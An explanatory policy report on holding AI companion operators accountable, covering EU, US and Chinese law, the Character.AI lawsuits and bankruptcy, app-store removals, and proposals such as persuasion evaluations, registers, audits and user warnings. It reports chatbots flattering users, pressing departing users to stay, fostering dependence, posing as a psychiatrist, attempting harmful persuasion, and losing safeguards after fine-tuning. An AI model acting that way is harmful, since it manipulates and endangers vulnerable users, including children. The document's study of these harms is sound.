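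The GDPR applies to anyone who decides how and why to process people's personal data, unless they do it for purely private purposes. It covers the man in Lyon, whichever model he runs, because he keeps notes on his users' families, jobs and marriages. But it governs how he handles that information, not what Mara persuades users to do. The Italian decision would have been much the same if Replika had never tried to influence anyone.

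Consumer law addresses influence more directly. EU rules on unfair commercial practices forbid businesses from misleading customers about a product's main characteristics, and the Commission notes that they apply even if everyone knows the chatbot is an AI. The rules could cover a chatbot that recommends a fund without mentioning its operator's commission. They are less useful against flattery, because a chatbot that agrees too readily makes no false claim about the product.

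In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the law has no exemption for small operators. In January 2025, three organisations filed an FTC complaint against Luka, alleging that it used fake testimonials and a design that exploited vulnerable users to sell upgrades. Anyone can file such a complaint, and it does not establish liability until the agency acts on it, although Mills lists this one among the legal actions that have established liability.

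The FTC's own main step was an inquiry in September 2025, when it ordered seven well-known companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they measure and limit their companions' effects on children. Such an order makes a company explain itself to a body that can punish it, which is most of what accountability requires.

Enforcement can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In February 2023 Replika restricted its romantic features under pressure from regulators, and users described grief when their companions changed. An authority that shuts a site down overnight may do some users more immediate harm than Mara's pleas did.

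### China's rule against dependence

China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026 and go further than any of these laws. According to TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*, AI services may not "excessively cater to users", induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. The rules also restrict romantic companions for children and require safety evaluations.

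This covers the flatterer and probably Mara's pleas, neither of which clearly breaks European law. But it is hard to decide when catering becomes excessive. Typical models are already about as warm as the chatbots that produced the most attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trials, so a strict reading could forbid the way most chatbots ordinarily talk. A looser reading would give officials wide discretion over what people may talk to, which should worry anyone who values private conversation.

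ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all have platforms on which people create companions, and the government can easily find those companies. A rule about what a service does to its users also applies to a small operator with a downloaded model, but it is harder to enforce when the model runs on a private server.

### Character.AI in court

Families have tested American law mainly by suing Character.AI. *Character.AI weighs sale or new funding amid legal and cost pressures* describes a Florida suit over a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming a bond with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Two Texas families also sued. One alleged a chatbot had encouraged an autistic 17-year-old to consider killing his parents because they limited his screen time. The other alleged the service had exposed an 11-year-old girl to sexualised content.

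In the Florida case, the company argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product. This mattered because a family making such a claim must show that the design was unreasonably dangerous, but does not have to show that anyone intended to harm their child. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

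No jury has decided that either. According to Mills, the company settled five wrongful-death suits in January 2026. A settlement can be a serious consequence, but it does not establish liability, and it ends the case before a trial can produce public answers.

Character.AI responded to the pressure by barring under-18s from open-ended chat. It announced the ban in October 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*), and the ban took effect in late November. Kentucky sued the company anyway on 8 January 2026. *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) calls this the first chatbot-harm case by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that a replacement feature called Stories still let minors set up explicit and romantic scenes between characters.

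Pennsylvania instead used medical licensing law, which long predates chatbots. Its State Board of Medicine sued in May over a chatbot that posed as a licensed psychiatrist. The law does not require proof that anyone believed the character or followed its advice.

The company then filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October, according to a court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million, which the company blamed on high development costs. It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Lawsuits may have contributed, but the bankruptcy was not a penalty for harming users.

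A firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform at an auction in December with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Neither deal is final, and the court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the judge agrees, anyone with a claim from before the sale, including a user the service harmed, would generally have to seek payment from the proceeds, not from the new owner, even if the service is still running. The two deals would bring in at most $44.7 million in cash, less than the company owes.

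The sale also includes users' conversations. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only bidder disclosed before the auction was formed a day before the company picked it. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer will keep the platform running and will not receive accounts or data of users under 18. Adults' chats would go to the new owner so that users can carry on where they left off.

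### Scope or enforcement?

Nearly all of these laws apply to the man in Lyon, and none of the main European and American ones exempts an operator for being small or for using open weights. For him, the gap is mostly in enforcement. Someone has to notice a site with 400 users, find out who runs it and decide that he is worth pursuing, when the largest fine under Article 50 might not cover an hour of an official's time. So far, regulators and families have mostly pursued companies that were already in the news.

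Outside China, a companion that flatters its user, makes her dependent or slowly turns her against a policy may break no rule, as long as it discloses that it is an AI and causes no significant harm. Stricter enforcement would not change that, because the law does not cover these kinds of influence. *Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* argues that companions need their own theory of harm, since existing law deals with only parts of the problem. The disclosure rules also do not apply to people who publish altered model weights without running a service, although their work may end up in hundreds of apps.

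| Law | Conduct it covers | Who bears the duty | One person using open weights | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | Whoever offers the system or uses it professionally | Covered | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Failing to disclose that a chatbot is an AI; failing to mark generated content | The provider, which includes most operators | Covered if they offer a chatbot; not if they only publish free weights | National authorities, or the AI Office if the provider also made the model |
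| GDPR | Misuse of personal data | Whoever decides how and why to process the data | Covered, except for private use | National data-protection authorities |
| California SB 243 | Failing to disclose, to prepare for talk of suicide or to protect known minors | Anyone offering a companion platform to users in the state | Covered | Injured users, through the courts |
| New York companion law | Failing to give regular notices or to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | Anyone operating or providing a companion | Covered | State attorney general |
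| US federal consumer law | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Businesses | Covered if run as a business | FTC |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Excessive catering, inducing dependence, damaging relationships | Services offered to the public | Probably covered if offered in China | Chinese regulators |
| American injury lawsuits | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence | Whoever made or supplied the product | Probably covered, but may have no money to pay | Injured people and their families |

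## Ways to make operators answerable

Most proposals for making operators answerable would help with only one or two of the four conditions of accountability: identifying the operator, observing its conduct, tracing the effects and imposing a consequence. Many would also work better on large companies than on the man in Lyon.

| Proposal | What it would help with | Operators it would reach | Main cost |
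|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for harmful persuasion | Observing what the developer has built | Those who use the model unaltered | Small, since software runs the tests |
| Safeguards that survive fine-tuning | Preventing some harm | Those who alter open weights | Models that honest users can adapt less freely |
| Duties on app stores, hosts and payment firms | Identifying operators and imposing consequences | Those who need such firms | Firms may drop lawful services to be safe |
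| Registration | Identifying operators | Those who comply | Paperwork and loss of anonymity |
| Incident reporting | Tracing severe harm | Mostly larger companies | Disclosure of users' private crises |
| Outside audits | Observing conduct | Any whose service a tester can use | Expense, and privacy if auditors read real chats |
| Disclosure and warnings | Helping users resist | Any, if someone else gives the warning | Users may resist good information too |

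### Testing models before release

A model that refuses to help with a crime may still try to persuade someone else to commit it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) to measure this, using 600 statements that range from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and calls for violence. The researchers tell a model to persuade someone of a statement. A second model plays a person who rejects the statement, and a third judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The third model's judgements matched those of human raters 84% of the time. Because the person being persuaded is simulated, researchers can test topics that would be unethical to try on people.

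In a 2025 test by the research organisation FAR.AI, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion in most of the clearly harmful cases, and Claude 4 Opus did so in about 30%. FAR.AI gave the results to the developers. Newer models then made far fewer attempts, according to FAR.AI's report *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*.

The improvement did not last everywhere. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted harmful persuasion less than 10% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always complied. When the researchers set Gemini to reason at length before answering, its rate fell from about 90% to 25%. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures are mainly useful as evidence that developers can fix the problem and that it can return with the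 next release.

APE covers little of the influence that companions are likely to exert, and has no test for flattery, hidden commissions or pleas to stay. A test of willingness like APE works best where almost everyone agrees that the persuasion would be wrong. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to promote conspiracy theories only 15% to 20% of the time. Developers could raise that figure, but they could hardly make a model refuse to argue against a rent law, because students and campaigners have good reasons to ask for such arguments.

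It is also a poor guide to altered models. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's customer service for fine-tuning, which screens training data. The model's refusal rate on the harmful subjects fell from 10–40% to 0–3%. Someone who downloads a model's weights avoids that screening and may not need to alter the model at all. In a student project, Begmuratov ran the conspiracy part of APE on four open-weight models, which attempted persuasion in 85% to 100% of cases.

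Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but none yet reliably withstands a determined person. Persuasion is probably especially hard to guard against. A developer can omit weapon-making instructions from the training text, but a model needs much the same skills to explain something well as to argue for it.

### App stores, hosts and payment firms

If an operator can remove the safeguards, another option is to put pressure on the companies it depends on. In November 2026, Apple removed Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax, from its App Store worldwide. The app had 11 million monthly users, according to *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026). ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had collected accounts from parents who found sexual and abusive conversations between the app's characters and their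 children. *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that Apple acted after the journalists asked it for comment, and that it cited sexual content as the reason.

Removal from an app store can hurt an operator's business. An earlier version of Talkie was unavailable in some countries' App Stores from December 2024 to February 2025. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that average daily downloads fell by about 16,800 in that period (Fernandez, 2026, *Chatbot IA sur l’App Store*). Over two months, that would be about a million downloads. But this was only partial accountability, because the only public explanation at the time was unspecified "technical reasons" (Chen, *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store*).

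The 2026 removal also left much of the service running. Google Play still offered the app when the investigation was published, and Faisal (2026), in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*, says the website and the copies already on iPhones kept working. Apple did not give emotional manipulation as a reason for the removal. De Freitas and colleagues had reported in 2025 that Talkie often pressed departing users to stay, and the app remained in the store for more than a year.

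App stores have been similarly slow with "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. Apple and Google both ban these apps from their stores, but a watchdog group found them with simple searches in 2026. Apple then removed 15 and Google removed seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reports that Apple removed more in July after legal action accused it of allowing them. App stores can evidently act within days, but they seem to need a journalist or a lawsuit to prompt them, which a legal duty to check might change.

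Many of the smallest operators run websites, which app stores don't control, but they still need somewhere to run the model and, if they charge, someone to collect the money. A law could require hosting, cloud and payment firms to verify who their customers are and to cut off a service when an authority orders it. This would reach Noé Campo, the one-man operator in Paris, because he takes payments from a handful of subscribers, but it would miss an anonymous free site run from a home computer. The law could also require hosting firms to inspect the conversations on their machines, but that would be far more intrusive. There is little evidence so far on how well either requirement would work for companions.

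### Registers and incident reports

A register of companion services would list who owns each one, how to contact them and perhaps which model they use. It would be most useful when a service changes hands, as OpenCharacter did. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge in Character.AI's bankruptcy made the company reveal who was behind the first bid for its users' chats, an investment firm called Octave Advisors. Users of a small site have no judge to order that kind of disclosure.

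A mandatory register would help even though operators with something to hide would not sign up, because an authority can prove that a service is missing from a register much more easily than it can prove manipulation. A payment firm could also check the register before accepting a customer. Registration would be a nuisance for someone who runs a character for twenty friends, so the rule would need an exemption for very small private groups.

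Incident reporting would help investigators trace effects. Suppose that in a year one user in 10,000 has a breakdown to which a companion contributed. A site with 400 users would have such a case about once in 25 years, so its operator could not recognise a pattern. A thousand sites of that size would together have 40 cases a year. If reports showed that most of these involved the same altered model, investigators would have reason to examine it, though they would still have to allow for breakdowns that would have happened anyway.

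Operators have little reason to report harm they caused, so reports from users and families may be more useful. The Bureau reports that Meetali Jain's legal organisation has heard from hundreds of people about harm from chatbots. Neither kind of report will capture a change of belief that the user never notices.

### Audits from outside

Auditors can ask many chatbots the same questions and compare the answers. A study published by the Hoover Institution had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. The study measured how slanted the answers seemed, not whether they changed anyone's mind or whether such a change would be bad. Separating beneficial influence from harmful influence is harder, and *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard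 test for doing so.

With a companion, an auditor can pose as a user. If a chatbot does something in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The five manipulative apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested pressured departing users in 37.4% of replies. At that rate, an auditor who says goodbye seven times has a better than 95% chance of seeing the pressure. The assistant in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, so an auditor would need 87 conversations for the same 95% chance of seeing a mention, which a program could hold in an afternoon.

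The calculation assumes that the auditor talks about the same things as ordinary users and recognises slanted remarks. It also assumes that the operator cannot tell the auditor from a customer. For example, Mara might plead only with people who have paid for six months, so an auditor with a new account would never see the pleading.

At least one company changed its policy soon after outside testing. A reporter at the Bureau found characters on Character.AI, including a "doctor" and a "therapist", that implied they were real people. A week after her story, the company announced its ban on under-18s, according to the Bureau's newsletter, The Spark. Families were already suing the company, so the story may only have hastened the decision.

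Samples of real transcripts would show what long-term users see, but someone would have to read intimate conversations because automatic detectors mostly miss changes of belief. A less intrusive rule would require operators to keep dated copies of their system prompts and character descriptions. These records don't include users' private conversations, and even Campo could store them for almost nothing. An operator could falsify them, but an auditor could check them against the chatbot's behavior in tests.

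### Telling the user

Several laws now require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes a July 2026 experiment on whether disclosure protects people. In it, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label added almost no information.

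A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it should hide its aim. Opinion in this group moved by only 6.3 points. These participants also supported stronger penalties for the campaign, so such disclosure might put some public pressure on operators as well as protect users. But it depends on operators telling the truth. The paper recommends making these disclosures binding and open to audit, though the operator would still be difficult to find.

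A general warning doesn't have this weakness, because a school or a phone maker could give it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a chatbot, some participants read a short text explaining that language models may have motives other than accuracy, that people can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present only one side. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. For most participants, the chatbot argued against the view they started with.

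Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with plausible values from 37% to 60%. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally.

Warnings clearly helped, but the reduction of "roughly one-half" is less certain than it sounds. People without a warning shifted by an estimated 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and warnings lowered the average shift by about 2 points, or about a quarter. The researchers got a different result because they calculated a percentage for each topic and type of warning before averaging. The 8.4 estimate is also very uncertain.

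Suspicion can also stop people from accepting good information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to correct an economic misconception that each of 2,144 Americans held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, one group saw a blank screen and another read about bias in general. Two other groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and one of these also saw a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

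| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with Altman's supposed politics and the photograph | 0.86 | 28% |

The share of people who gave up the misconception entirely fell from 34% with no message to 22% with the strongest one. People who saw the strongest message stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more. The researchers took the consensus among orthodox academic economists as the correct view, and a supporter of rent control would dispute that view on at least one of the six topics. Still, the result suggests that a politician could make an accurate chatbot less persuasive just by calling it partisan.

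In both sets of experiments, people read the message just before a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Nobody knows whether a warning would still work on a user's two-hundredth evening with Mara. The results also concern politics, whereas a warning with labels made little difference to sales of sponsored books. Warnings may help less when persuasion is indirect. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes a psychologist's example of a user who asks about dinner and is told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

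### Privacy, speech and small operators

Any duty to store or inspect conversations creates a collection of users' secrets. Attorneys general say that the chats for sale in Character.AI's bankruptcy come from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The company says it will withhold the minors' data. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that a therapist character had promised testers that whatever they shared "stays just between you and me". *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a chatbot quoted in a Justice Department filing called itself a "safe, confidential space".

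The court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). A site with 400 users is unlikely to get that much attention if it fails. If every operator had to keep transcripts for inspectors, many of those transcripts would be stored on servers like Campo's, and he admitted to the Bureau that he still needed to encrypt his users' data.

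Rules about what a companion may say also limit what adults may choose to hear. Participants in the Stanford workshop that Linthicum describes disagreed about how much emotional intimacy companies should allow and when protecting adults becomes paternalism. Duties on hosting and payment firms make this problem worse, because a firm that earns a few dollars from a companion site and risks a large fine will probably drop the site at the first complaint, even if the complaint is unfair. Rules on disclosure and record-keeping restrict speech less, but they would not stop Mara from flattering users.

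Fixed costs favour large companies. If a yearly audit cost $5,000, Campo would need more than four years' income to pay for one, while the cost to Meta would be negligible. Exempting small operators would solve this, but it would excuse the people nobody is watching. A better compromise is to ask all operators for low-cost measures, such as a contact address, honest disclosure and dated system prompts, and to require audits only of larger services or after a credible complaint. Some duties could also move away from operators. The Stanford report favours having the user's device check age instead of each app, although no trusted system can yet do this on a large scale.

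Strict rules for well-known companies can also push users towards less visible ones, as happened when Character.AI excluded teenagers. Cristina López G., who co-wrote a report on harmful chatbots, told the Bureau that banning small sites one by one does not remove the demand for them. She said some users already teach each other to build chatbots without safeguards. A regulator that counts only the sites it has closed could miss users who move to other sites or build their own chatbots.

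Moving abroad only partly protects an operator. A Singaporean subsidiary of MiniMax runs Talkie, and Apple could still remove the app from its store in every country. An operator who wants paying customers in Europe needs other firms to help him reach them and collect their money, and those firms may be easier to find than he is. If he charges nothing and runs the model at home, authorities could still ask internet providers to block his site, but he could soon move it to another address.

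Authorities should probably leave alone a woman who runs Mara at home for herself, since checking on her would mean searching her computer.
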